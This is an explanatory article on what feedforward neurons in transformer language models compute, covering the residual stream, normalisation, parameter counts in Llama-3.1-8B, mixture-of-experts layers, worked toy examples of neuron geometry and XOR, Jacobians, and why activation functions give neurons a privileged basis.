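# Feedforward neurons in transformers and what a single neuron computes

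## The feedforward layer and its place in a transformer

A transformer, the neural network design behind almost every current language model, alternates attention layers with feedforward layers. Many researchers call a feedforward layer an MLP, for multilayer perceptron. The layer takes a list of numbers that represents one piece of text and multiplies it by a matrix to get a longer list, in which each slot is a neuron. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the longer list and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length.

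Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, have studied neurons closely because a neuron is about the smallest part of a model that one can single out, record and switch off. Many neurons have no single recognisable job, or at least no obvious one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, take it as well known that a neuron often represents several unrelated concepts. How far a single neuron has a single role is still an open question, and any answer depends on what the neuron takes in and where its output goes.

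### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 is a family of models from Meta with downloadable weights, which are the numbers set during training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. A model first replaces each token of the text with its vector from an embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The length of each vector, d, is the model's width, which is 4,096 in the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights.

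From then on the model keeps one vector of length d for each token position, and keeps adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after block i is

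r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention layer's output and m(i) the feedforward layer's. Nothing overwrites the stream. A layer can remove what an earlier layer put there only by adding its negative.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another, so anything a position's vector contains about earlier tokens came through an attention head. At each position, several heads work in parallel. Each head scores the current and earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights.

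Before a layer multiplies the stream's vector by anything, most current models rescale it. There are two common recipes. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides each coordinate by the root of the mean square:

x_i / √(ε + mean of x²)

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take the vector (1, 7). Its root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm gives (0.2, 1.4); its mean is 4 and its standard deviation 3, so LayerNorm gives (−1, 1). Doubling the vector to (2, 14) changes neither result. That matters for neurons, because the stream's vector can grow as layers add to it, and normalisation hides the growth from the next layer. Both recipes then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned constant as well. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can fold these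 learned parts into the matrix that comes next, which is why descriptions of neurons often leave them out.

The first transformer applied normalisation after adding each layer's output to the stream. Harvard NLP (2018) moved it in front of the layer in their reimplementation to simplify the code, and most later models also put it there. Some designs use several normalisation steps around the attention and feedforward layers. The developers of A.X K2 used this scheme in their previous model but dropped it as redundant, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

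After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. This produces one number per token, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to every other token by about 2.7. Because the residual stream is a sum, every neuron in the model has a path to the logits, either directly or through later layers.

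### The layer as a formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation system and wrote its feedforward layer as

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is a row of 512 numbers. W₁ has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, so xW₁ is a row of 2,048 numbers, and b₁ adds a learned constant to each. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. W₂ has 2,048 rows and 512 columns, so multiplying by it brings the result back to 512 numbers, and b₂ adds a constant to each.

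Later models changed the nonlinear function and often dropped the constants, so a more general form is handier:

FFN(x) = g(xW_in)W_out

With n neurons, W_in has shape d × n and W_out has shape n × d, and g acts on each of the n coordinates separately. The input x is the stream's vector after normalisation. Column i of W_in holds neuron i's input weights, and row i of W_out is the vector the neuron adds to the stream. Papers write the same arithmetic in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues write vectors as columns and put the matrix on the left, which makes a neuron's input weights a row of W_in. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) name the matrices K and V in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*.

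The feedforward layer applies the same weights to each position separately, though each block has its own weights. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) writes this as [FFN(X)]_i = FFN(x_i), where each row of the matrix X represents one token. Row i of the output therefore depends only on row i of the input. The token "bank" starts with the same embedding after "river" as after "savings". A feedforward layer can respond differently to the two only because an attention layer has already added information about the neighbouring word to the residual stream.

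Without attention, a transformer can predict the next token only from the present one. Elhage and colleagues analyze a transformer with no layers, just an embedding and an unembedding, and note that the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows the present one. Adding only feedforward layers would not raise this limit. The model could compute a far more complicated function, but its only input would still be the present token.

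### How many weights, how many neurons

The hidden width is usually four times the model width d, as in the 2017 design. W_in then has d × 4d weights and W_out has 4d × d, for a total of 8d². An attention layer has four matrices, one each for the queries and keys that produce the scores, the values it adds up, and the output. Each matrix is d × d when the heads together span the full width, for a total of 4d². With d = 512, the feedforward layer has 2,097,152 weights and the attention layer has 1,048,576. This is why Wang and colleagues say that the feedforward part holds two-thirds of a transformer layer's parameters.

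Current models depart from the rule of four. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in many studies of neurons, has a width of 4,096 and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 feedforward layers, a ratio of 3.5. Each feedforward layer also has three matrices instead of the two in the formula above, because each neuron reads the stream twice and multiplies the results. The module listing for the 8B model in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows that all three matrices connect 4,096 coordinates to 14,336 neurons and have no bias. The model therefore has 14,336 × 32 = 458,752 neurons. Each has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, for a total of about 5.64 billion feedforward weights.

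*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reproduces the configuration that lists the remaining sizes, which are enough to count all the model's parameters.

| Part of Llama-3.1-8B | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layers | 5,637,144,576 | 70.2% |
| Attention layers | 1,342,177,280 | 16.7% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 1,050,673,152 | 13.1% |
| Normalisation | 266,240 | under 0.01% |
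| Total | 8,030,261,248 | |

Within a block, the feedforward layer has a little over four times as many weights as attention. Its three matrices hold 10.5d² weights. Attention's four matrices hold only 2.5d², because groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks two of the matrices to a quarter of their size. The large embedding tables lower the feedforward layers' share of the whole model's weights to 70%.

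The number of neurons varies widely with model size. The original translation system, with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, had 24,576. The version of GPT-2 medium that Gurnee and colleagues used in their experiments has 98,304. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 126 layers of 53,248 neurons each for the largest Llama 3 model, a total of about 6.7 million, which is too many to inspect by hand.

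### Two uses of the word "neuron"

Here, a neuron means one coordinate of the hidden vector between the two matrices, together with the weights leading into and out of it. Its activation is the value of that coordinate at a particular token. The activation changes from token to token, while the neuron is a fixed part of the model.

Some papers use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the vector that represents a token, which in a transformer is a coordinate of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues list several, going back to 2019. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) follows this usage and gives Llama-3.1-8B "4096 neurons per layer", which is the width of the residual stream. It also counts 33 layers, presumably the 32 blocks plus the embedding, for a total of 135,168 neurons. Counting feedforward neurons instead gives 458,752.

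A hidden coordinate has its own nonlinear function and its own input and output weights, whereas a coordinate of the stream has no function of its own, and every layer adds to it. Arora and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for small sets of coordinates that could by themselves account for the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. Sets from the hidden vector were about 100 times smaller than sets from the feedforward layer's output, which has the same coordinates as the stream. This was only one simple family of tasks, but a 100-fold difference is unlikely to be noise. A claim about "neurons" in one paper may therefore not carry over to another, so it is worth checking the number of neurons per layer that each paper states before comparing them.

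### Mixture of experts

Llama 3 is a dense model, in which every neuron computes an activation for every token. Many of the largest recent models instead use a mixture of experts. Each block replaces the single large feedforward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router uses a small learned matrix to score each expert for the token, keeps the highest-scoring experts, and turns their scores into weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Some designs also include a shared expert that processes every token. Developers can add experts, and therefore parameters, without a matching rise in the arithmetic per token.

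*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a current example. Each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 3,072 neurons. Each token uses six routed experts and the shared one, so only 21,504 of the layer's 1,182,720 neurons, fewer than 2%, compute anything for that token. Across the whole model, 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token. The first three layers choose the routed experts by a fixed function of the token's identity instead of a learned router.

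A neuron inside an expert still has input weights, a nonlinearity and output weights. But the router's weight for the expert also scales what the neuron adds to the residual stream, so the size of that contribution no longer depends on the neuron's activation alone. When the router doesn't select an expert for a token, the expert's neurons have no activation for that token, rather than an activation of zero, because the model never multiplies the token's vector by their weights.

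DeepSeek-V4-Pro also differs from the single residual stream design by keeping four parallel vectors per position. Before each layer, the model combines the four into one vector of the usual length d. After the layer, it adds the output back to all four in varying proportions and mixes the four with one another. The feedforward layer still receives and returns d numbers, so the description of a neuron's own computation still applies, but tracing where the neuron's output goes takes more work than in Llama.

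## What one neuron computes, step by step

The formula FFN(x) = g(xW_in)W_out describes a whole layer at once. Multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix amounts to scaling each row of the matrix by the matching number and adding up the results, so the formula splits into one term per neuron:

FFN(x) = Σ g(x·w_in,i) w_out,i

The input vector w_in,i is neuron i's column of W_in, and the output vector w_out,i is its row of W_out. The layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' terms, apart from the constants that some models add. Swapping two columns of W_in along with the matching rows of W_out doesn't change the function the layer computes, so the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

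*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the layer as this sum and links it to the name "key-value memory", in which input vectors are keys and output vectors are values. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines a neuron as a pair of input and output vectors. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses the same sum to introduce its study of arithmetic in Llama 3 models, but the sum leaves out the second input vector that Llama's neurons have.

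### Read, threshold, write

Each term of the sum takes three steps to compute. First, the dot product x·w_in multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products to give one number, the pre-activation z. Then the activation function g turns z into the activation. Finally, the layer scales the neuron's output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

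This toy example has a stream with three coordinates and a layer with two neurons. The input is x = (0.5, 1, −1), g is ReLU, and we leave out normalisation for now.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector | (1, 2, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Pre-activation | 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5 | −0.5 + 0 − 1 = −1.5 |
| Activation | 2.5 | 0 |
| Output vector | (0, −0.4, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| What it adds | (0, −1, 2.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

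The stream becomes (0.5, 0, 1.5). Neuron A has brought the second coordinate to zero and turned the third from negative to positive. Neuron B has added nothing, and would have added nothing with any output vector.

Both neurons read the same x, so neither can affect the other. A neuron in a later layer reads the updated stream. Suppose one has the same input vector as B. Its pre-activation is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so it fires, meaning its activation is above zero. The pre-activation rose from −1.5 to 1, and the whole increase comes from neuron A. It equals A's activation (2.5) times the dot product of A's output vector with the later neuron's input vector (1).

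The same bookkeeping works in a real model. Everything in the residual stream got there by addition, so a neuron's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from the token's embedding, the attention layers and all the neurons in earlier layers. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write it as

z = Σ c_s (u_s·w_in) / Z + b

where c_s is the activation of an earlier component, u_s is its output vector, Z is the number by which normalisation divides the stream, and b is a constant. They report that most of the dot products u_s·w_in are close to zero, which suggests that a typical neuron depends on only a small share of what came before it.

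To test this, they ranked the earlier components by how much each one's contribution to a given neuron varies across text. They kept the top-ranked components and replaced the rest with their averages. They then checked whether the altered pre-activation still distinguished tokens where the neuron's activation exceeded 0.5 from other tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, keeping the top 5% of components gave a score above 0.9 in most layers of four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Keeping a random 25% gave only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers.

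A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model has about 43,000 neurons and attention coordinates upstream of it, so keeping 5% still leaves more than 2,000. The experiment also took Z from the unaltered model, and it shows that the chosen components are sufficient, not that they are necessary. When Knittel and Pfister applied the cuts in every layer at once, errors built up with depth. Choosing components separately for each neuron then lost most of its advantage over a single ranking for all neurons at somewhere between 5% and 10% of components for the two smaller GPT-2 models, and between 15% and 25% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. All five models are small by current standards.

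### The geometry of one neuron

Neuron A's input vector (1, 2, 0) is an arrow in three-dimensional space. Inputs that have the same dot product with this arrow form a plane perpendicular to it, and A has the same activation everywhere on that plane. For example, (0.5, 1, −1), (2.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 100) all have a dot product of 2.5 with the arrow, so they lie on the same plane.

The plane where the dot product is zero passes through the origin and cuts the space in two. Neuron A fires on one side and adds nothing on the other. With more coordinates, the plane becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The side where the neuron fires is called a half-space. A bias shifts the hyperplane away from the origin without turning it.

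Neuron A's contribution is always a multiple of (0, −0.4, 1). With ReLU, the multiple is never negative, so the contributions lie on a half-line. Activation functions that dip slightly below zero also allow small contributions in the opposite direction. Gurnee and colleagues likewise describe a neuron's input weights as determining when it activates and its output weights as determining its downstream effects.

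How much a neuron adds to the stream depends on both its activation and the length of its output vector. If we double A's input vector and halve its output vector, the activation at x becomes 5, but the contribution stays at (0, −1, 2.5). At least with ReLU, the two versions make the same contribution on every input. So a ReLU neuron with an activation of 5 doesn't necessarily add more to the stream than one with an activation of 2.

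A neuron's input and output vectors can point in related directions. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares them by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A neuron with a cosine near 1 adds more of the direction it has just detected, and a neuron with a cosine near −1 removes some of it. Neuron A has a cosine of about −0.33, so its output reduces the dot product of the stream with A's input vector from 2.5 to 0.5.

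Gerstner and Schütze computed these cosines for 12 recent models, whose neurons each have two input vectors. For the input vector that bypasses the nonlinearity, the median cosine in every model was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. They used only the weights, so the result describes what neurons would do if they fired, not how often they fire.

### Why direction matters more than length

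In a real model the input has been through normalisation. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, this places it on a hypersphere, the many-dimensional version of a sphere's surface, with radius √d. Every input therefore has the same length, once the learned weights of the normalisation have gone into the input vectors, and the pre-activation without a bias is

z = √d × |w_in| × cos θ

where |w_in| is the length of the input vector and θ is the angle between it and the input. For a given neuron, only the angle varies. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes any component along (1, 1, …, 1), so a neuron behind a LayerNorm can't respond to that direction at all.

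A neuron can respond strongly even when almost all of its input lies in directions that its input vector doesn't pick up. Llama-3.1-8B has a width d of 4,096, so an input of length √d has length 64. If the neuron's input vector has length 1, such an input pointing in a random direction gives a pre-activation that is typically about 1 in size, positive or negative. A pre-activation of 5 would be far outside that range, yet it requires a cosine of only 5/64, or 0.078, which means an angle of about 85.5 degrees between the input and the input vector. Real inputs don't point in random directions, so their typical pre-activations may differ.

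Those other directions still affect the neuron indirectly. If an earlier layer adds a large vector perpendicular to w_in, the stream gets longer, and normalisation shrinks the component along w_in. If the stream's length doubles this way, the neuron's pre-activation halves.

Normalisation also changes how the layer responds to scale. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) states that multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. With normalisation in front, if the stream doubles, the layer still adds the same vector as before, so it changes the stream's direction by less.

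### What takes more than one neuron

One ReLU neuron can't copy a number. If z is negative, its activation is zero and the value is gone. Two neurons with opposite input vectors and opposite output vectors can do it together, because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

for every z. Give neuron A a partner with input vector (−1, −2, 0) and output vector (0, 0.4, −1). At x = (0.5, 1, −1) only A fires, and the pair adds 2.5 × (0, −0.4, 1). At −x only the partner fires, and the pair adds −2.5 × (0, −0.4, 1). Either way the pair carries the dot product through unchanged, as if there were no nonlinearity.

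*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes of this kind for setting a transformer's weights by hand to carry out an algorithm. One recipe, which leaves out normalisation, uses two neurons per coordinate to make a layer output −x, erasing the layer's input x from the stream. In a model with d = 512 and 2,048 neurons per layer, this uses half of the layer's neurons.

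A ReLU neuron's activation also never falls as its pre-activation rises, so a single neuron can't pick out a middle range of values. Three neurons with the same input vector can, if their biases differ. Write t for the dot product they share. The sum

ReLU(t + 1) − 2 ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1)

is zero up to t = −1, climbs to 1 at t = 0, falls back to zero at t = 1 and stays there. Each neuron contributes one bend. In general, a sum of ReLU neurons that share an input direction is a piecewise linear function of t, a graph of straight segments joined end to end, and Yang and colleagues show how to build any such function of one variable exactly. A graph with n segments takes n + 1 neurons: two to carry the starting slope, as in the copying pair, and one for each of the n − 1 bends.

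The best-known limit on a single neuron involves combining two yes-or-no inputs. The function XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the proof that one unit cannot compute it to Minsky and Papert in 1969. A unit that fires only for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have to meet four conditions on its weights w₁ and w₂ and its bias b:

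- w₁ + b > 0, to fire at (1, 0)
- w₂ + b > 0, to fire at (0, 1)
- b ≤ 0, to stay off at (0, 0)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, to stay off at (1, 1)

Adding the two conditions for firing gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the two for staying off gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so the four conditions can't all hold. Geometrically, no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Flipping the sign of the output vector doesn't help, because the neuron would then have to fire on (0, 0) and (1, 1) instead, which requires the same line.

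Two neurons are enough, and there is more than one way to arrange them. Jurafsky and Martin use

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

while the general recipe that Yang and colleagues give for yes-or-no functions reduces, for XOR, to

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

In the textbook version, one neuron fires when at least one input is 1 and the other fires when both are. In the cookbook version, each neuron fires when its own input is 1 and the other input is 0. None of these four neurons computes XOR on its own, so someone who recorded them one at a time could describe each briefly and accurately and still miss that each pair together computes XOR. They would also describe the two versions differently, although both give the same output for all four input combinations.

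The difference in neuron count between arrangements grows with the size of the problem. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, extends XOR to any number of inputs. The cookbook's recipe uses one neuron for each combination of inputs that should produce a 1, which is 512 neurons for ten inputs. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that ten are enough, all responding to the sum of the inputs but with different biases. Both results use weights chosen by hand, so they show that a solution exists but not which arrangement training would find.

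### Each input selects its own linear map

Now change the input x by a small amount δ. Neuron i's pre-activation z_i changes by δ·w_in,i. Its activation changes by roughly g′(z_i) times that, where g′ is the slope of the activation function, and the change in the output runs along w_out,i. Summed over all neurons, the layer's output changes by about δJ, where

J = Σ g′(z_i) w_in,iᵀ w_out,i

The product w_in,iᵀ w_out,i is a column times a row, so it is a d × d matrix. J is the layer's local derivative, or Jacobian. ReLU's slope is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when its pre-activation is negative, so J is the sum of these matrices over the neurons that fire.

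At x = (0.5, 1, −1) only neuron A fires, and J has the rows (0, −0.4, 1), (0, −0.8, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying x by this matrix gives (0, −1, 2.5), which is the layer's whole output, not just its response to a small change. This works for every ReLU layer without biases, because once the set of firing neurons is fixed, the rest of the computation is matrix multiplication.

If the third coordinate changes from −1 to 1, neuron A's pre-activation stays at 2.5, but B's rises to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so B fires as well. Adding B's matrix to the sum makes J the matrix with columns (−1, −0.4, 1), (0, −0.8, 2), (1, 0, 0), and the output becomes (0.5, −1, 2.5). The input crosses B's boundary when the third coordinate equals the first. The slope changes there, but the output doesn't jump, because B's activation starts from zero.

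The layer therefore applies one of many linear maps, depending on which neurons the input switches on. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) describes each region where the same neurons stay on as a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided shape without dents, formed where the neurons' half-spaces overlap. Neurons A and B cut three-dimensional space into four such regions, with one linear map for each.

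*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well a local map holds for larger changes, using learned features in place of neurons. It used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, on both the input and the output of the computation. Subtracting 1 from an input feature, whose median value was 2.5, changed an output feature almost exactly as the Jacobian predicted in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. This figure may overstate the Jacobian's accuracy, because many entries in these matrices are close to zero, and a prediction of almost no change is easy to get right.

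In ReLU, the ratio of a neuron's activation to its input z equals the function's slope at any nonzero z. The two generally differ in smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 1, SiLU's ratio is 0.73 but its slope is 0.93, so a small change in z affects the activation more than the ratio suggests. The Jacobian uses the slope, so multiplying the layer's input by it no longer gives the layer's output.

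In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) restores an exact match by freezing the nonlinear factors in the neurons, attention and normalisation steps at their values for one particular text. The resulting matrices reproduced the final output vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision. This accuracy follows from the algebra, however complex the model. The more informative finding is that a few directions account for most of each matrix, and many of those directions correspond to plausible next tokens. The match holds only for the text at which the factors were frozen, so the matrices must be recomputed for any other text.

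## Why the nonlinearity defines the neuron

A neuron is one coordinate of the feedforward layer's hidden vector. A vector's coordinates depend on the choice of axes, and only the activation function g singles out one set. This is easiest to see by removing g, since matrix multiplication alone does not distinguish one set of axes from another.

### The layer without g

Without g, the layer's formula becomes

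FFN(x) = (xW_in)W_out = x(W_in W_out)

Without the nonlinearity, the layer would just multiply its input by W_in W_out, which is a single d × d matrix. In the 2017 transformer, with d = 512 and 2,048 neurons, one matrix with 262,144 weights could then replace two with a total of 2,097,152. Adding neurons wouldn't help, because 512 are already enough to produce every 512 × 512 matrix.

The individual neurons also lose their identity. Take the toy layer from the previous section, where neuron A has input vector (1, 2, 0) and output vector (0, −0.4, 1), and neuron B has input vector (−1, 0, 1) and output vector (1, 0, 0). At x = (0.5, 1, −1) their pre-activations are 2.5 and −1.5. Without ReLU, the layer adds

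2.5 × (0, −0.4, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (−1.5, −1, 2.5)

Now neurons C and D replace A and B. C's input vector is the sum of A's and B's input vectors, and D's is their difference.

| | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector | (0, 2, 1) | (2, 2, −1) |
| Pre-activation | 1 | 4 |
| Output vector | (0.5, −0.2, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.2, 0.5) |
| What it adds without g | (0.5, −0.2, 0.5) | (−2, −0.8, 2) |

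The total is again (−1.5, −1, 2.5), and the two layers also produce the same output for every other input. Asking what neuron A is for would make little sense, since a layer without neuron A computes the same function.

The same trick works with any invertible n × n matrix M, because

(xW_in M)(M⁻¹W_out) = xW_in W_out

The columns of W_in M are the new input vectors, each a linear combination of the old ones, and M⁻¹ adjusts the output vectors to compensate. M can rotate the axes, stretch them or tilt them towards one another. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument about any vector with only linear operations before and after it, using word embeddings as their example.

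With ReLU back in place, the two pairs are no longer interchangeable. A and B add (0, −1, 2.5), as in the previous section. C and D both have positive pre-activations, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so they still add (−1.5, −1, 2.5).

### Which changes of axes survive

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes remain harmless for a given activation function. Write h for the vector of pre-activations. A change from h to hA is harmless if some invertible matrix B satisfies

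g(hA) = g(h)B

for every h. One can then replace W_in with W_in A and W_out with B⁻¹W_out, and the layer's output stays the same.

Their proof that this rules out mixing neurons is short. Suppose a new neuron mixes two old ones, so that its pre-activation is p = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ and neither coefficient is zero. Its activation g(p) would have to equal b₁g(h₁) + b₂g(h₂). Differentiating both sides with respect to h₁ gives

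a₁g′(p) = b₁g′(h₁)

Changing h₂ changes p, which can change the left side but not the right. The two sides can agree everywhere only if the slope g′ is constant, which makes g a straight line. If g isn't a straight line, each new neuron must be a single old neuron, possibly rescaled.

The activation function determines which rescalings work. The table covers neurons with one input vector and compares four common functions: ReLU, its smooth versions GELU and SiLU, and squared ReLU.

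| Activation function | Changes that leave the layer's output the same |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering neurons, and multiplying each pre-activation by a positive number |
| Squared ReLU | The same as for ReLU |
| GELU | Reordering neurons |
| SiLU | Reordering neurons |

Doubling a ReLU neuron's input vector can be offset by halving its output vector, as in the example of neuron A. For squared ReLU, doubling the input vector quadruples the activation, so the output vector must shrink to a quarter. No rescaling of the output vector can offset the doubling for GELU, because it multiplies the activation by 2.32 when the original pre-activation is 1 but by 0.29 when it is −1. The same is true of SiLU, for which the two factors are 2.41 and 0.89.

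Requiring the equation to hold for every h matters because a particular layer may have more freedom than the table allows. For example, the layer that outputs −x with two ReLU neurons per coordinate works equally well if its pairs of neurons read along a different set of perpendicular axes, because each pair passes its dot product through. A trained layer is unlikely to consist entirely of such pairs.

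Godfrey and colleagues also checked the theory on a small image classifier. They changed the axes of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering with positive rescaling than after a random rotation, because the later layers could exactly undo the reordering and rescaling but not the rotation.

They also joined the first half of one network to the second half of another with the same design but a different random start. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy dropped by less than 10% at all but one of the layers tested. An unrestricted linear connection did better and nearly matched the original networks. So training produces the same kind of axes each time, but one network's neurons aren't simply a reshuffled copy of another's.

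### Privileged axes, and the residual stream

A vector has a privileged basis when the architecture singles out a set of axes. The hidden vector of a feedforward layer has one because the nonlinearity g acts on each coordinate separately. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is why their circuits were much smaller in neuron coordinates than in the layer's output.

The residual stream has no privileged basis in this sense. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that you can rotate the stream's axes, along with every matrix that writes to it or reads from it, without changing the model's behaviour. RMSNorm allows this once its learned weights are merged into the next matrix, because rotation preserves lengths. LayerNorm is a slight exception because it removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

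In trained models, however, the stream's axes are unequal. Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates instead of being concentrated in one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied the effect in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value for at least one token in a batch of about 131,000.

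They also measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and needs no threshold. Along randomly chosen axes, a vector's coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The stream's kurtosis was far above 3 along its original axes but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were specific to the original axes.

The next experiments tested possible causes of the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike did not remove them. Rotating every matrix of this modified model after training barely changed its loss, so the trained model didn't depend on the special axes. Models trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and each layer performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3.

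The remaining suspected cause was Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to update weights during training. Adam scales the update for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not firmly conclude that Adam was the cause. A later LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the idea on a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam produced no privileged basis, which is fairly direct evidence that Adam is the cause, though from a very small model.

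Special axes can therefore come from the architecture or from training. Rotating the axes of a feedforward layer's hidden vector changes what the model computes, while rotating those of the residual stream changes only the coordinates used to describe it.

### What a privileged axis doesn't guarantee

A feedforward layer has the same privileged axes before training, when its weights are random and its neurons don't respond to any particular feature. So the symmetry argument shows that a neuron is a real part of the computation, unlike an arbitrary direction in a linear layer, but not that the neuron has a meaning people can name.

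*Softmax Linear Units* similarly argues that a privileged basis makes it plausible that features line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. It mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Combining features this way may help the network, for example if it has more features to represent than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

Some evidence suggests that an activation function draws features towards the axes. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in three image models matched a predefined visual concept, then rotated the axes and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU acts on the vector they examined, the count fell as they rotated further from the original axes. In a ResNet-50 retrained without that ReLU, the count didn't fall, and in ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that point, it rose.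 Before rotation, these two models also had far fewer matching units than the standard ResNet-50.

We would expect this if the nonlinearity makes features more likely to line up with neurons. But the test covered only concepts that people had listed in advance, and image models may differ from language models.

### Four activation functions compared

With z as the pre-activation, the four functions are

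- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))
- ReLU²(z) = max(0, z)²

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 | 9 |

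*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) treats ReLU, GELU and SiLU as one family, z × σ(βz), where β sets how sharply the function switches on. The formula gives SiLU at β = 1, closely approximates GELU at β = 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows. Each function multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1. In ReLU the factor jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, while in GELU and SiLU it rises gradually.

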